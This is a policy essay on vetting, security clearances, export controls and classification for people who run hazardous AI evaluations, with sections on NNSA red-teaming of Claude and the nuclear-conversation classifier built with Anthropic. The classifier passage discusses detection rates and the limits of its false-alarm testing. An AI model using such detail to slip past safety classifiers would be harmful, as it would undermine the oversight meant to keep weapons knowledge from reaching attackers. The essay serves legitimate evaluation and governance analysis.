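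Jones lists the main limits of temporary clearances, however: the applicant's record must contain nothing that calls her eligibility into question, the clearance normally lasts no more than a year, and the government can withdraw it without an appeal. Amsel might never have received one because of her medical debts and her friend in Shanghai, although the agency eventually cleared her. Many experienced virologists have colleagues abroad, so the people a team most wants may be the least likely to qualify for a temporary clearance.

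A temporary Secret clearance also doesn't cover Restricted Data, the American category for information about nuclear weapons design. It may therefore be no help to a team that needs a physicist for a classified nuclear evaluation.

With provisional access, a job this short can end before the full vetting does. The virologist with a temporary Secret clearance finishes on day 106, and the final decision comes around day 197, three months later. If investigators find something alarming after she leaves, she will still remember what she read. In practice, the quick checks were her only vetting for this job, and the full investigation can protect only material she might be hired to read later.

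The company should choose its other controls on that assumption. A supervised room and a short list of answer keys take a day or two to arrange and work equally well regardless of what an investigator later finds.

A small evaluation firm that has never done classified work faces a further delay, because the government must clear the company as well as the person. Under the contractor rules on eCFR, a firm can't apply for its own clearance and needs an agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. The firm must appoint American citizens as its security officer and insider-threat officer, and its senior manager must be eligible for a clearance. The company and personnel checks can run at the same time, but nobody sees anything classified until both have finished. A six-person firm with a foreign chief executive might have to change its leadership to take one classified contract.

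### Who counts as foreign

The visiting reviewer mentioned earlier, a virologist from a London university, can't get an American clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes narrow exceptions, including limited access authorizations for foreign nationals and access to NATO secrets for citizens of member countries working on a particular NATO contract. Neither is practical for staffing a routine evaluation.

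Clearance rules and export rules exclude different people. Consider a Canadian on a work visa, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States, and a Shanghai-born biologist who became an American citizen. Only the biologist can get a full clearance. Under export law, the Chinese permanent resident generally counts as a US person and can see controlled technology without a licence, while the Canadian is a foreign person and may need one.

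Government institutes add their own rules. CAISSI requires American citizenship for employment. Its chemical and biological team writes benchmarks and runs evaluations with national security implications, so the requirement covers the kind of work this virologist would do. The Chinese permanent resident could read controlled data at a private company but couldn't join that team. CAISSI's work is also in person, although it says some forms of engagement may allow other arrangements. It wasn't hiring for the team at the end of September 2026.

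The UK AI Security Institute has been more flexible. Its job advertisements in 2025 said that it might be able to hire people of any nationality, and encouraged those who didn't meet the standard civil service rules to apply. Recruits had to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, and the institute strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check. Some jobs required more vetting. Foreigners can still have difficulty, because British vetting officers normally want about three years of UK residence for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A biologist who arrived from Toronto last year may be hard to vet until she has lived in Britain longer, but she doesn't need to change her citizenship.

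Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, cite an estimate by the research centre CSET that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A citizenship rule would exclude fewer than that, because the figure includes immigrants who have become Americans and Americans who took a degree abroad. If half of the group were citizens, the rule would exclude 35 per cent of leading researchers, though the true share could be higher or lower.

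The estimate also concerns AI researchers, so it is of little use for judging the effect on the virologists and chemists who write answer keys. It is most relevant to the engineers who run models and elicit their capabilities. Even the lower figure would be a serious loss among these engineers, since few people do this work well.

### The licence order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The order included allied countries and foreigners inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

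Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and stopped its foreign employees from using them. After two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June and the company began restoring access. Khawam and Schnabel point out that this settled the matter only for those two models, and that the government could issue a similar order about another company's models. They also cite a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept that idea out of an executive order issued the same month.

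The rule was meant to restrict foreigners, but it also cut off American customers, because a company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can comply only by blocking everyone. The rule also ignored what vetting is supposed to find out. A Canadian engineer whom the company had checked for years lost access on the same day as a stranger with a new account, while an American employee with large debts to a foreign company could have kept access.

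A government that believed a model was dangerous might defend the order as the quickest option. Nationality is easier to check than loyalty, at least for employees, and investigating thousands of people individually would have taken months. That argument is reasonable for an emergency lasting days, but it doesn't justify staffing evaluation teams this way permanently.

The suspension lasted 18 days, longer than some evaluators have had to test a model before its release. An evaluation team that depends on foreign engineers should know in advance which tests the rest of its staff could run without them, and should keep written instructions good enough for those staff to run them.

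### Why some Chinese nationals may be kept off CBRN tests

Export rules make it harder to assign some Chinese employees to weapons-related tests. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses, let a company release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence. They have no comparable exception for China, but the company can apply for a licence for a named employee. Under ITAR, which covers military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

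A company often can't tell beforehand which rules will apply to a model's answer. Ordinary business questions are unlikely to elicit military technical data, but people running a CBRN evaluation deliberately try to elicit weapons-related material, so a controlled answer may appear on the screen before anybody can classify it. If a Chinese national on a work visa sees it, the company may have made an export that the government would never have licensed.

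Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect companies to keep some employees away from such tests while letting them use the models for other work. This restriction generally doesn't apply to Chinese citizens with permanent residence. A manager who excludes every Chinese-born colleague goes far beyond the rules and risks a discrimination claim.

The employee is excluded because of legal exposure, not because anyone suspects them. Explaining this to the people affected would help, as would offering them work of equal standing, such as building test software with harmless example questions. Even then, some of the engineers who know the model best can't see how it behaves on the most dangerous tests.

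### Bringing outside experts into government quickly

In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law and AI studied whether the US government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks during an AI-related crisis, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Its researchers interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profit groups, and examined the laws under which agencies hire. They concluded that the government couldn't bring experts in that quickly; even its faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months.

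The three most promising procedures each have a limitation. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone and share the cost with their employer, but the employer can't be a for-profit company. Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but those people can't do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A allows broader duties but no cost sharing, so a well-paid engineer may have to take a large pay cut.

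For a hazardous evaluation team, these gaps affect engineers more than biologists. Under the first procedure, an agency could borrow a virologist from a public university, but not the person who knows how to get the best performance out of a new model if she works for the company that made it.

Clearances are one of several obstacles that LawAI describes. Many AI experts aren't citizens. Some have used drugs in ways that clearance rules discourage, particularly in places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. Those who hold shares or options in an AI company may have a conflict of interest, and few would sell their holdings for a month-long job. Employers may also refuse to lend their best people in a crisis, when the employers themselves need them most.

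The conflict-of-interest rules seem more worth keeping in evaluation than LawAI's emphasis on speed might suggest. An engineer with stock options in a company shouldn't decide whether its model has passed a bioweapons test. She could still teach the government's evaluators how to run the model, if someone else grades the answers.

LawAI recommends that agencies list their current experts, make more use of contracts that can start at short notice, reform clearances and improve their own ability to hire. It also recommends new hiring powers and a national reserve of experts the government has already cleared. It thinks only the reserve, of these six measures, might be enough by itself.

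### Pools, partial access and borrowed trust

The government has begun moving towards a reserve. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the federal personnel office to create a vetted pool of outside AI experts. Horizon has an interest in the idea because it runs a fellowship that places experts in government.

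Vetting a pool would cost much less than retainers, training and time away from other jobs. At DCSA's prices, Top Secret investigations for 50 people would cost about $295,000, and continuous vetting about $4,000 a year after that. Contractors can't simply build their own pool, because the government forbids them to request clearances in order to keep a "cache of cleared employees".

The pool also needs enough people in each speciality. Suppose the 50 include ten virologists, each with a 30 per cent chance of being free at short notice. At least one will be free 97 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent if there are only three. An outbreak, though, would keep most virologists busy at once. If each one's chance fell to 10 per cent, none of the ten would be free about a third of the time.

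A register of people who understand biological weapons, with notes on their debts and foreign friends, would attract spies. Czyz notes that two intrusions disclosed in 2015 compromised vetting files and other records on more than 22 million people. The office running the pool could limit the damage from a breach by giving users only names, specialities and clearance dates, and storing the investigation files elsewhere.

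Partial access is quicker to arrange because it needs no new institution. While a company checks the virologist's references, she can review harmless practice items or questions that reveal little on their own, then move on to answer keys once the checks are done. On a classified test, an uncleared specialist might check the underlying science in an unclassified version while a cleared government scientist handles the rest. This works only if someone can separate the unclassified science from the rest without ruining the question. If the question tests whether a model can connect several steps, separating them may remove what needs checking.

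Accepting vetting that someone else has already done saves the most time. Within the Pentagon, transferring an existing clearance to a new organisation took up to two days in the spring of 2026, compared with months for a new clearance. Separate officials still decide on access to compartments. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can halt a transfer, and that industry has no reliable timetable for resolving one. Even so, a team that urgently needs a virologist for classified work should look for one who is already cleared before sponsoring someone who isn't.

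AI companies could similarly share vetting records for freelance graders, who may work for several of them. If five companies each spend ten days on the same checks, sharing could save up to 40 days of waiting. But a thief who passed one careless check would then get into all five companies, and an honest grader could lose all her work because of one false allegation.

Companies can reduce that danger by sharing facts and letting each employer make its own decision. With the grader's consent, one company could confirm that it saw her passport, checked her degree and found no criminal record on a certain date. The next company would still ask about her current foreign contacts and decide for itself. If she disputed the result, she would have to challenge only that company's decision.

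## Classified testing and proposals to require clearances

AI companies can share vetting records for biology graders because nobody needs a clearance to read an unclassified answer key. Tests of nuclear-weapons knowledge are different because U.S. law classifies much of the subject no matter who writes it down. A company therefore can't build a good test without help from cleared government scientists.

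### What the law makes secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out part of a weapon design from textbooks has created Restricted Data, even if she has never held a clearance or opened a government file. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passes it on intending to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

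Courts have hardly tested that reading. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing a journalist's article on how hydrogen bombs work, pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on it.

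No comparable law covers biology, so the virology questions that Ruth Amsel writes from journals normally stay unclassified. In December 2011 the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, made a nonbinding recommendation that two research teams leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. A majority of the board later supported publishing revised versions of the papers, and journals published both in 2012.

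This difference affects who can write and mark a test. A company that hires virologists can write, debate and correct an answer key. A physicist who learned the answer to a weapon design question through classified work can't share it with the company. Even telling an engineer that a model's reply is correct may disclose a secret, because it confirms something the engineer could only guess. A physicist without a clearance can speak more freely, but may not know whether the reply is right.

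### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer to work on evaluations with the NNSA and the department's national laboratories. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

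NNSA staff asked the questions. Neither the agency nor Anthropic seems to have published how many testers there were, what clearances they held or whether any Anthropic employees joined them. Access to Top Secret Restricted Data normally requires a Q clearance, so the testers probably had one.

With the model inside a secure environment, testers could ask it about classified matters without sending their questions to a company's ordinary servers, and could compare the replies with what they knew. However, uncleared engineers can't read such transcripts, so they can't tell whether a poor answer came from missing knowledge, a refusal or a badly worded question. The test may therefore miss an ability that the model's own developers would have known how to draw out. Anthropic didn't publish the findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

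More is public about the classifier that the NNSA and Anthropic began building after a year of red-teaming, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides built it without showing each other everything. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on invented conversations and sent the NNSA the results to check.

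| Material | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Classified weapons knowledge | The NNSA and the national laboratories |
| List of warning signs | The NNSA and the Anthropic team building the classifier |
| Example prompts from the NNSA | The NNSA and Anthropic |
| Invented test conversations and their scores | Anthropic, then the NNSA |
| Real users' conversations | Anthropic |

The engineers therefore learned what a suspicious conversation looks like, but not necessarily why it is suspicious. If the classifier missed something, the NNSA could tell them the label was wrong without explaining the physics. Similarly, graders in a biology team can write derived summaries for safeguard engineers.

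In the first tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons-related conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. Those figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test conversations were weapons-related, because the classifier's only errors, 3.8 per cent of all conversations, were the 5.2 per cent of weapons-related ones it missed (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so roughly 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still flag none of 80 about one time in twenty.

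The test therefore couldn't rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to matter on real traffic, where very few people ask about building bombs. Once Anthropic began using the classifier, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool cleared them after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

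Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that any of this achieves much. In comments relayed in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise security theatre, arguing that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal them. That is a reasonable challenge to tests of the 2024 models, but it is weaker now that models can do research-level physics. The born-secret rule exists because a capable physicist can work out such secrets from public knowledge. The red-teaming results are unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether Khlaaf was right about Claude 3.

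The partnership also depended on good relations between the company and the government. A company that relies on one agency for its nuclear tests can lose them over an unrelated dispute. In February 2026, after a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

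That June, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with a long section on chemical and biological tests and no section on nuclear ones. Readers learn, for instance, that seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet took part in a trial on novel chemical agents, and that the model made arithmetic errors and struggled with molecular notation. But a regulator or customer without a clearance can't tell whether the nuclear tests had stopped or had continued with the results kept secret.

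Private organisations can restrict publication without classifying anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* commits the industry group to releasing material on AI and nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it. This commitment should stop careless publication by the group's members, but it does not bind anyone else, and reviewers without clearances may not recognise a secret.

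### CAISSI and tests on secret systems

In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed CAISI and now calls CAISSI, had already signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Its own tests were mainly unclassified. In November 2024 it set up a task force with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, which gave it a way to reach experts who already held clearances.

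CAISSI has since turned further towards national security and also works with developers in classified environments, but it has disclosed very little about that work. For such a test, the developer can supply a copy of the model that runs on a classified network or send cleared staff to help the government's testers. Supplying a copy requires fewer clearances, but sending staff makes it more likely that someone present knows how to get the model's best performance. Either way, the developer's other engineers have to rely on whatever CAISSI can release. The centre can also publish detailed results when the work is unclassified, as shown by DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it helped to build.

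A test may need clearances even if the questions are ordinary. In 2026 Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used Mythos to look for flaws in highly sensitive government computer systems, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*. The systems and whatever the model found in them were secret, even though asking a model to look for weaknesses in a network is not.

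Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the head of the NSA had said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official told the Associated Press only that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in that time. Finding a flaw is much easier than using it to break in. Outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate without the classified report.

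### The cyber review of August 2026

In August 2026, the White House introduced a review in which even the standard for judging a model is classified. An executive order in June had directed agencies to create the review for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the order, a developer works with the government to decide whether its model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give government testers access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order requires protections against leaks and insiders, and states that it creates no licensing system.

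OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies sent representatives to discuss the review, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The White House announced no agreements afterwards and did not release the framework, the list of models it would likely cover or the start date for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly seen a draft and sent joint comments. The review reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although a dangerous open model is harder to control after release.

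Classifying tests can keep attackers from using a detailed hacking benchmark to improve their own systems, and can keep developers from training their models to stay just under a published threshold. But a small company with no cleared staff may not be able to find out whether its model is near the threshold until it asks the government. Customers won't know which tests a model passed or how it compares with a rival.

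Five Democratic senators objected on 3 August. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked for a public framework with a sound technical basis. They wanted to know how officials would decide whether a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They gave the administration 30 days to reply in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models.

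The request for an annex is a sensible compromise, because none of the senators' questions needs a secret answer. Officials can name the agency that decides and explain how to appeal without revealing any test items. On 7 August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) still described many of the details as confidential.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written before the review took shape, criticizes the June order on similar grounds and contrasts it with European law. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, but its powers are published and it can appoint independent experts to help. The European arrangement also has problems, because developers are wary of giving a regulator more access than they must.

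### The NSA's proposals on code-breaking

In all these cases, people need clearances because they handle government secrets or work on government systems. A December 2026 proposal could extend clearances to companies' own research.

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering new restrictions on the use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described three ideas:

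- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking results.

These were proposals that the NSA had shared with companies. Reuters couldn't establish whether they would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. They concern code-breaking research, so they might cover an evaluator who measures whether a model can break ciphers, but nothing in the Reuters report suggests they would cover someone writing CBRN test items, such as virology questions.

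Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, the two sources said. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) also cites an Axios report that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow the research.

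A clearance rule would fit awkwardly into the existing system. An agency sponsors someone whose duties involve classified information, but company cryptographers can do much of their work with public algorithms and mathematics. To require clearances for that work, the government would probably have to classify the findings, bring the work under government contracts or create a new kind of licence.

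### What clearances would add

One argument for extending clearances to private evaluation teams is that the government would do the vetting, using records that no employer can search.

However, the government can check its records on a person without granting a clearance. American law requires people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, including in private laboratories, to pass an FBI security risk assessment. The assessment looks for specific disqualifying facts, such as certain convictions, and does not grant access to classified information. Congress could create something similar for people who handle the most hazardous answer keys, though it would be regulating access to information rather than to pathogens.

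The second attraction is the criminal penalties for leaking classified information, but these mostly depend on whether the information is classified, not on whether the person has a clearance. The penalties can include much longer sentences than those for leaking company secrets. A person who leaks a company's unclassified answer key might face only a lawsuit or, like Linwei Ding, a trade-secrets charge and a short sentence. If Amsel got a clearance, her virology questions would still be unclassified, so she would face much the same legal consequences for leaking them as before.

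Clearances would probably help most by giving evaluators access to classified threat information. Intelligence agencies may know which weapons a hostile group has tried to make and where it got stuck. Evaluators who know this can test whether a model helps at that point. A team working only from public sources may spend months on a step that gives attackers no trouble. Not everyone on a team needs a clearance. One or two cleared people could advise on priorities, or an agency could pass on an unclassified list, as the NNSA did with its warning signs.

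OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports a strong government role in code-breaking. On a 6 December podcast, he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's interest in it, and said officials were right to decide who sees what and when. His reasoning is hard to extend to biology because the government has no comparable history of running that field in secret.

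### Who would lose access

If the government required clearances, it would also decide who may study a subject. Someone who fails to get a clearance now loses the chance to do certain government work, but under a broader rule she could lose her profession, with little prospect of help from the courts. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or keep them off the research.

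The dispute with Anthropic in February gives companies a further reason to worry. An administration angry with a company could delay its employees' clearances, and it would be difficult to prove why. Governments already have that power over contractors, but a contractor can look for other customers.

Other critics argue that the restrictions wouldn't work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, predicting that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. By early December, the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one source, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the delay amounted to about two-thirds of the American lead. The comparison is rough, because the lead in code-breaking may differ from the lead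 in general ability. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts argued that such controls would damage the security they were supposed to protect.

This objection is stronger for ciphers than for weapons tests. If an algorithm has a weakness, anyone can find it, and banks and hospitals need a warning so that they can switch to something safer. An American company that stops looking may leave them exposed to a foreign government that keeps looking. Foreign experts can write virology answer keys too, but an American firm doesn't make the public safer by writing its own and letting more people read it. Wider access to an answer key improves the test, but a few well-chosen reviewers can do that too.

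The effect on independent evaluators would be more serious for weapons tests. Many aren't American citizens, and the small firms among them would struggle with the months of waiting for clearances and the rules for cleared companies. If only cleared people could test models for weapons knowledge, the government would choose the testers and control the results while also buying the models, and nobody could check whether it reported the results honestly. Readers already have to take much of what companies report about their own biological tests on trust, and with a classified test they might not even see a score.

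### Whether the government could require it

Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied the related idea of the government classifying private AI research. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), they concluded that courts would treat this as a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on private speech before anyone publishes it. Courts presume that such bans violate the First Amendment. To defend one, the government must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher consider research classification a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI, so they had no reason to exaggerate this obstacle.

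A particular working attack on a cipher that banks use might meet that test. A rule covering all sensitive cryptography research probably wouldn't, because it would also stop work that threatens nobody. Weapons answer keys fall between the two. The harm could be irreparable, but the government would struggle to show that it was immediate, because an attacker would still need materials, skill and months of work.

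Mark and Scher find the Atomic Energy Act the most useful precedent, but it has produced few rulings on free speech. Prosecutors avoid trials that might reveal more secrets, and when they do bring a case, they often use other laws. For example, Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had passed documents including nuclear weapons data to Israel, but prosecutors charged him with espionage offences rather than under the Act.

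A cryptography case came closer to settling the question. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court held that computer code could be protected speech, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges also ruled for him. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the Supreme Court never considered it. Mark and Scher therefore treat the case as persuasive but not binding. They also read it narrowly, because Bernstein was an academic who used his code to communicate ideas to other people.

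Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers commercial AI research, but that courts might protect it less than academic work. They also argue that text a model writes probably counts as the speech of the person using the model, but Peter Salib, a law professor whom they cite, maintains that AI outputs aren't protected speech. If Salib is right, the government could more freely restrict an attack that a model discovered and wrote up by itself than one that a mathematician found.

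Unlike the scheme Mark and Scher examined, a clearance requirement would restrict who may do the research as well as what they may publish. The government could argue that running a powerful model is an activity it may license, like operating a laboratory. That argument seems plausible for access to a model that does not refuse requests, but is less convincing for writing test questions or working on mathematics, where the research consists largely of writing.

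The government would also need legal authority. Mark and Scher expect courts to require a new law from Congress before agencies impose major restrictions on AI, and Reuters' report identified no law authorizing the NSA's proposals. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private research, but only through patents. It lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if the government paid for none of the work. In 1978 officials issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist who had designed a cipher device, and withdrew it within months after he protested publicly.

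Officials may get further by asking for cooperation than by requiring it. In 1981, after several years of friction between the NSA and university cryptographers, a panel of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. Because researchers could ignore the NSA's comments, the arrangement largely avoided the constitutional problem. An AI company that wants federal contracts, export licences or classified threat information has much more to lose by refusing such a request than a professor did.

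Contracts can make such cooperation binding. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that his book contained no classified information. An AI company could similarly agree that only cleared staff will run certain tests, and make that a condition of employment. Such an agreement couldn't bind an independent evaluator who has signed nothing, uses a public model and writes her questions from the open literature.
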